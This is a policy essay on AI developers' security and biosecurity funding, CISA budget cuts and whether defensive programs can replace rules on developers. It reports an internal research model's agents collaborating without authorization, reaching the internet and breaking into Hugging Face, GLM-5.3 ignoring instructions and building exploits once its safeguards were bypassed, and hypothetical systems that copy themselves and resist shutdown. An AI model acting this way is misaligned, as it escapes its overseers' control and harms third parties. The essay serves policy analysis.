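OpenAI has described cybersecurity as a model for how society could become resilient to AI, which makes worldwide cybersecurity spending a natural comparison. Gartner (2025), a research company, put that spending at $213 billion for 2025. Its latest forecast, reported by Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027.

The developers' programs equal between 0.03% and 0.6% of the 2026 figure. The forecast increase for 2027 alone, $28.6 billion, is about 19 times the high estimate for everything in the table. So if AI resilience develops as cybersecurity did, the people who own the systems will pay for nearly all of it, rather than the companies that build AI.

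The ratio is a poor measure of how much protection the programs provide. Organizations spend most of the $247.5 billion defending themselves, and thousands of them buy similar products to protect against the same flaws. A single repair in a widely used library can protect all of them. The wolfSSL library is in billions of devices, so a good fix there costing a few thousand dollars could be worth more than a large company's yearly security budget.

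It also matters who spends the money, because a bank that doubles its security budget does nothing to protect a rural hospital. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with weak defenses. They call Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants "important but insufficient on their own". Spending $1 billion from Daybreak on poorly defended organizations could make a large difference to them, although it would add little to Gartner's total.

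Public money plays a larger part in biodefense. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided roughly $2.8 billion for the national stockpile of medical supplies, the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures (BARDA) and the fund that buys them. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant is about 0.6% of that. But those programs mostly develop and buy medical products, while SecureBio looks for new pathogens, so its grant may add more than a 0.6% increase in their budgets would.

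### What better protection would cost

It is more useful to compare the programs with the cost of the missing protection than with current spending, which may not be close to the right amount. Good estimates of that cost are rare, and the best-known ones are older than the models that prompted these programs.

The most concrete estimate for open-source software came from the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF, which in 2022 proposed ten improvements, including security training, code reviews and faster patching, at a cost of about $150 million over two years. AI developers have given $14–16.5 million in cash, about a tenth of this. If credits count at face value, Glasswing, the Defender Advantage Fund and OpenAI's $10 million bring the total to slightly more than the plan required. But much of the plan was work by people, which credits can't pay for directly, and the plan did not account for AI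 sending maintainers thousands of reports a year.

The queue of unpatched flaws gives a more current estimate of the task. By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. OpenAI's run on Linux cost about $1,270 in model use for each flaw it validated and patched. At that price, drafting patches for Anthropic's whole queue would cost $5.6 million. Anthropic has announced up to $135 million in credits for software security, about 24 times as much. Paying people to check and finish the patches might cost more. If each flaw took two to five days at $800 a day, that work would cost $7–18 million.

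Those times and wages are guesses, and the queue would keep growing while people worked through it. Even with funding, it takes time to find or train people who know a project well enough to judge a patch. But the calculation suggests that open-source security needs fairly little additional cash, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily provide. Its credits are already worth far more than patching this queue would cost.

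Infrastructure costs far more to protect because somebody has to deal with each organization separately. CISA, the federal cyberdefense agency, sends people to test the defenses of infrastructure operators. It proposes to cut $19.3 million from this work, which could mean 240 fewer tests, Cybersecurity Dive reports, or about $80,000 per test. At that price, testing each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States once would cost about $4 billion. Testing a small utility should cost less than the average, and AI could make tests much cheaper. But a test only finds weaknesses, and replacing old equipment could cost much more.

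Even Daybreak's $1 billion would pay for only a quarter of those tests and leave nothing for hospitals, power companies or any other country. OpenAI is relying on its models to do the work more cheaply than people can. The size of the pledge will probably matter less than whether the models can do that for a utility with 30-year-old pumps and no security staff.

The gap is largest in biosecurity. In 2021 the White House published a plan to prepare the United States for pandemics, including vaccines, treatments, tests, early warning and protective equipment. The estimated cost was $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. SecureBio's grant is less than 0.03% of that total. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would cover 38% of the plan if all of it went to pandemic preparedness, but the Foundation intends to spend much of the money on curing diseases such as Alzheimer's.

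The plan's largest items were vaccines and treatments, but some other defenses are much cheaper. If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, or 1.2% of the Foundation's pledge. A well-chosen $300 million might do more good than the least useful $10 billion in the plan, so neither the 0.03% nor the 38% measures how much safer people would be.

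### Cuts to public defenses

Most resilience plans assume that public agencies will do what companies and donors don't. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund defenses, build early warning systems and pass information quickly to the organizations that need it. They prefer this to restricting AI models, but they call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and recent events at CISA support that judgment.

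Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's staff, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked a federal watchdog to investigate how the losses had affected CISA's work, because little was known about the effects. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that the agency has reduced its help to infrastructure operators while the administration promotes AI tools for defense.

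The administration wants to cut CISA's budget further in fiscal 2027, but press reports differ on the amount. CyberScoop found a reduction of $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, perhaps because they start from different baselines. Congress had not yet passed a 2026 budget for CISA's parent department when officials prepared the proposal. CISA's own request, which Cybersecurity Dive examined, would cut $386 million and 867 positions.

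By CISA's own figure, the cut proposed for one year is at least twice, and perhaps 12 times, all the cash that developers are known to have given for defense since 2023. The cut to testing alone is larger than the developers' cash contributions to open-source security. CISA would also lose $45 million for training its partners and 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. OpenAI hopes to reach small utilities partly through federal programs, and advisers like these would have made the introductions.

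The request includes increases as well as cuts. CISA would gain 53 coordinators to work with states and territories, eight positions to help the agencies responsible for sectors such as water and electricity, and another 137 positions that it considers critical. It would also gain $66 million for monitoring federal networks.

The effect on staff is also uncertain. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, warn that the budget could require 900 more layoffs. But the request would leave CISA with 2,865 positions, and Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* put its workforce in June at about 2,200. If that is right, many of the positions to be cut are already empty, and CISA could hire several hundred people within the new limit. Its acting director planned to hire 300. New employees would need time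 to replace the lost experience, and hiring them would not restore the programs that the budget closes.

Election defenses have also shrunk, which matters because the companies' 2024 accord has lapsed. The request would abolish CISA's 14-person election security team. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers who helped keep elections secure.

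Congress can reject the president's proposal, as a House panel partly did the year before. The administration asked for a $495 million cut to CISA in fiscal 2026, and the panel approved a $134 million cut, according to MeriTalk. By the end of July, the House committee had approved all its 2027 spending bills and the Senate committee had considered none (Master, Duke and colleagues, 2026, *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed*). CISA has also begun a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), so infrastructure operators may not know until late 2027 which kinds of help they can still expect.

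## Whether defensive programs can replace rules on developers

Upstream rules would be unnecessary if defenses left so little risk that the rules had nothing useful to add. For that, the defenses would have to:

- cover every serious route to harm
- be in place before attackers gain the capability
- protect targets that can't afford much security, such as school districts and small utilities
- last when the companies or governments that pay for them change their priorities

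These conditions apply only to the replacement claim.

### The case for resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or release a pathogen, and that one such attack could be catastrophic. But Toner objects to nonproliferation as a response, which means keeping dangerous models away from attackers indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

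The objection rests on how training costs change. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so a government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few very large computing clusters. But once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. To keep a model that can help a novice attack the power grid out of circulation, the government would have to control more computers each year, eventually including ordinary ones. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of soil was a suspect.

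The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how fast prices fall. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

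Toner calls the time between the first dangerous model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use it to train infrastructure operators, build defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile equipment. Toner also wants to lengthen it by temporarily delaying open releases and better forecasting what models will soon be able to do.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue against nonproliferation on grounds of liberty. They are wary of government action that anticipates harm rather than responding to it, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think nonproliferation would probably do all three, and would grow more intrusive as models spread. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up,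 and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Their alternative depends heavily on government, which would have to pass laws and coordinate agencies as well as pay for defenses. They want experts to use AI to test the defenses of schools and power grids, and they want to reward people who find flaws in software outside the technology industry. In biology, they propose tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds, to see where the controls fail.

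Neither essay claims that defensive programs can fully replace rules on developers. Toner supports some delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time. They also describe transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do. Their arguments are against restrictions on who may have a model, and a duty to test a model or report an accident does not restrict access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats resilience as a complement to safeguards, and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), says preparation must "reinforce, not replace" governance.

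Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with older security tools is a weak point in their case. They point out that fuzzers have long found flaws faster than people can and have mostly helped defenders, although anyone could use them. But a fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person still has to turn it into an attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that an open-weight model can now do that too. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update. The researchers gave the published fixes to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, which worked out the flaws and built web pages that stole a file from anyone who visited. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tried, for about $1,000 of computing each, after they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments.

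The same method failed against Chrome, and the researchers made no claim about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall. Browser makers can also respond by shipping fixes faster. Kapoor and Narayanan have this sort of adaptation in mind, but it has to happen for every important piece of software, including those with maintainers who lack a staff like Mozilla's.

Their plan also depends on governments that they describe as bad at this kind of work. They reply that better policymaking would help with every future technology as well as AI. That is a good reason to attempt it, but policymaking may not improve in time. Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive within a few years, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

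### Whether defenses arrive in time

The buffer in cybersecurity, the time before open-weight models match closed ones, is now about half a year. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber abilities to a closed model from February.

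GLM-5.3 followed in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. The paper was published for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts these models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which would place GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another Chinese model has since matched Mythos Preview's successor. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5.

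Project Glasswing gave defenders a lead of roughly five to seven months. By the end of that lead, maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a precise condition for a head start to work. The chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere, and before the developer releases its own to the public. If deployment and substitution each happen at a constant average rate, the chance of success is:

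chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the defenders' average deployment time in years, λ is the same for the attackers' search for a substitute, and τ is the number of years until public release. Commey's baseline has sophisticated attackers taking a little over a year on average. That gives the following chances:

| Average time to deploy protection | Release after 5 months | Release after 10 months |
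|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 93% |
| 3 months | 71% | 80% |
| 12 months | 29% | 41% |

Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey treats the baseline as an illustration, but the pattern would hold for other plausible values. Cutting deployment time from a year to three months helps much more than doubling the delay, which supports Toner's emphasis on using the time well. Delay helps slow defenders most, but even with it they are more likely to fail than succeed.

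The disaster some people predicted has not happened. Anthropic warned in May that a Mythos-class model without safeguards would make it "dramatically cheaper and easier" for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released openly, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After the PHP flaws and many other serious disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this but was less sure "fine" was the right word, and expected an expensive period of adjustment.

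That supports the case for resilience, because it suggests software companies can absorb a good deal of disruption. But the evidence covers only a few months, and attackers may need more time to learn what the models can do. It is also weak evidence about biology.

### Coverage, reach and staying power

An attacker can choose the least protected route, so the gaps between programs matter as much as the size of the programs. Developers have directed little of their support to respirators and clean air, and earlier warning of outbreaks does little against a threat that doesn't spread.

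Poorly funded organizations are still the hardest to protect. OpenAI's Daybreak pledge is meant for them, and it could change this judgment if the company spends the money well. So far, the clearest gains have gone to organizations with engineers who can act on a list of flaws.

There is also no proof that the programs can last. The election accord expired after ten months, and model credits run out. Public programs are vulnerable too, as the cuts at CISA show. But a company can let a voluntary program lapse without announcing it, whereas Congress has to vote to repeal a law.

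### What gated access proves

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use their strongest models for cyber and biological defense. Glasswing's head start depended on those restrictions, so it is hard to cite the program as evidence that controlling models at the source is pointless.

But the restriction was voluntary, so an opponent of regulation can reply that companies will hold back dangerous models without a law. A supporter of a legal duty must also argue that some capable developer would otherwise release a dangerous model openly, that the law would bind that developer, and that delaying the release would help defenders more than attackers.

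Z.ai fits the first claim but not the second. It published GLM-5.3's weights after holding them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, a plan that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported when the company announced it. An American release rule would not have bound Z.ai. Meta is a better example for supporters of a law because it is American, releases weights, and has a chief executive who opposes withholding capabilities.

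Whether delay helps defenders depends on who can get the capability another way. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can't. Commey shows that if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives those attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar complaint about Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools. However, open release helps casual criminals even more, since they could never have obtained the model otherwise. Commey's model can support either restriction or open release, depending on how much harm these criminals would do.

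Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyze the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team instead ran the model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face still recommended that companies keep safeguards on the models they host, and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve. Commey suggests an alternative, an emergency mode for responders whose identity the developer has checked, with logs that investigators can review later.

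### Why companies underfund defense

A repaired software library protects everyone who uses it, including people who paid nothing for the repair. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Suppose a $1 million program would prevent $10 million of harm, and the developer would bear 2% of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. The program would save the developer $200,000, so the developer would lose $800,000 by funding it, although society would gain $9 million.

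Companies have some reasons to contribute to defense, since they use open-source software themselves, some of their leaders care about the risks, and credits attract customers. But they can be expected to give less than the work is worth and to prefer forms of help that also serve their business, which is consistent with what they have announced so far. The usual remedies for this shortfall are public spending and legal obligations.

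Commey points out that the same gap between private and social interests can distort release decisions in both directions. A company may restrict a model too much because selling access brings in revenue, or publish it too freely because wide adoption weakens competitors while other people bear the harm from misuse. The company's preference is therefore a poor guide to the public interest.

Defensive funding might also make developers less careful. If OpenAI's managers believe that a detection network will catch an engineered virus early, they may put less effort into stopping their models from helping to design one. People at SecureBio weighed this risk before taking the OpenAI Foundation's money, and they had good reasons to go ahead. The grant covers only one of several routes to a biological catastrophe and would not prevent most of the damage from that one, so a sensible manager would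 have little reason to relax. Taken to its conclusion, the objection also implies that charities should leave people unprotected so that fear makes companies careful.

Another reason not to worry is that companies still face lawsuits, government orders and damage to their reputations if their models help an attacker. But lawsuits and government orders depend on the law, so someone who uses this argument to defend developers' grants can't also argue that the grants make legal duties on developers unnecessary.

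Political cover seems the more serious danger. OpenAI could point to the Foundation's grants when asked to accept a costly safety measure, even if none of its engineers became less careful. Its formal position so far suggests otherwise. In June 2026, while the Foundation was finalizing its resilience grants, the company asked Congress for enforceable duties on frontier developers. But its president has given his own money to a political network that favors lighter rules. If SecureBio had refused the grant, outbreak detection would have been slower, and any added pressure on OpenAI would have been uncertain and probably small. SecureBio's staff can still campaign for regulation after taking the money.

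### Harms from a model's own behavior

Resilience programs mostly address misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm. A model may also deceive its developer or take harmful actions that nobody requested.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a case of this. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarizes, found that IM1, an internal research model, was mainly responsible. The company was testing it on cyber tasks with reduced safeguards. The AI agents collaborated without authorization, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

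Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented the intrusion, since a patched server resists an AI agent as well as a human attacker. But OpenAI was best placed to prevent it, because its staff chose the safeguards and network controls for the test. IM1 was not on sale, so a rule that applied only at public release would have missed it too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that deception and similar risks can't be handled at the point of use, because training creates the dangerous tendency and users can do little to detect it. Users may even be the victims, for example if a model blackmails them. This is one reason they want rules that cover the developer as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. Toner excludes these risks from the case for adaptation, because people have long dealt with criminals getting better tools but have never dealt with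 machines more capable than themselves.

Open release could combine the two kinds of risk. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a more extreme case, a system that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Many such systems might be harmless, but stopping a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult. Cloud companies could check their customers and banks could look for fraudulent payments to make it harder for such a system to acquire resources. The developer programs described here do little more than this to address the problem.

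### Holding upstream rules to the same standard

A statute is like a pledge, and the safety plan a developer files under it is an output. The outcome is a model that the developer tested, secured or held back because of the rule, and the final step is the share of dangerous models the rule reaches. As with defensive programs, a rule should be credited only with what developers would not have done anyway. Anthropic would have restricted Mythos Preview without a law, so a release rule would have added nothing in that case.

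Rules can easily miss the models they are meant to cover. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding because it spent longer working through each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would have a different flaw, because it would reward developers for not testing for those abilities.

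The rules would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. That would exempt startups, which answers much of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about compliance costs. But the threshold could still miss a small company that cheaply reproduces last year's best model.

Intervention can also hurt defenders, as it did in June when a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. The directive was an emergency order rather than a settled rule, and it was the kind of intervention Kapoor and Narayanan advise against. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

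Foreign open-weight models are the hardest problem for upstream rules. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, but it can't recall copies downloaded abroad. AISI says that once weights are public, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. *The Closing Window* adds that a dangerous model could very likely run on a computing cluster that no government was watching.

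American rules would therefore not have prevented the release of GLM-5.3. They could still reduce theft from American laboratories, govern open releases by American companies and cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. These aims are narrower than containing dangerous capabilities everywhere, and supporters of regulation should say so. But the limits of American law do not make defensive programs more effective.

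### Combining rules with defense

One option is to tie a model's release to the state of the defenses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open-weight release by the setting where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. Regulators or developers would compare the resulting risk with society's resilience at the time. A model could be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, once more people had installed the relevant fixes.

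Commey would use concrete milestones, such as tested patches and help for organizations that could not otherwise install them. For example, a developer might have to delay releasing its model until maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model found in 100 widely used libraries, or for nine months, whichever came first. This would give the developer a commercial reason to pay for patching. Someone independent would have to run the search, because a developer that reported fewer flaws could release sooner. Without the time limit, one slow project could block a release indefinitely. Regulators should also reconsider the delay if a foreign company publishes an equivalent model, since there would be less to gain from waiting.

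This would be much harder in biology. If adequate vaccines and stockpiles are ten years away, a rule that makes developers wait for them amounts to a ban, and legislators should debate it as a ban.

Governments could also require developers to contribute to defense. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were together earning roughly $100 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on that amount would raise $100 million annually. That is more than the average annual total of all developers' identifiable cash contributions since 2023. An independent fund could spend the money on maintainers' time, small utilities or respirators, and recipients would not have to please a particular company. The levy would address the public-goods problem and make funding steadier, but it would not overcome the scientific limits on how quickly a vaccine can be developed. Companies might also cut their voluntary giving or treat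 the payment as permission to take risks, so the law should state that paying the levy does not reduce their liability. The levy would have little effect on a foreign company that releases its model weights for free and sells nothing in the United States.

A duty to share test results early would cost less than either. Before releasing a new model, developers would tell agencies and major software projects what it can do, in enough detail for them to prepare but without instructions for an attack. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year on cyber tasks, so agencies and software projects could also use these reports to forecast what anyone with a modest budget will soon be able to do, including with models that American law can't reach.
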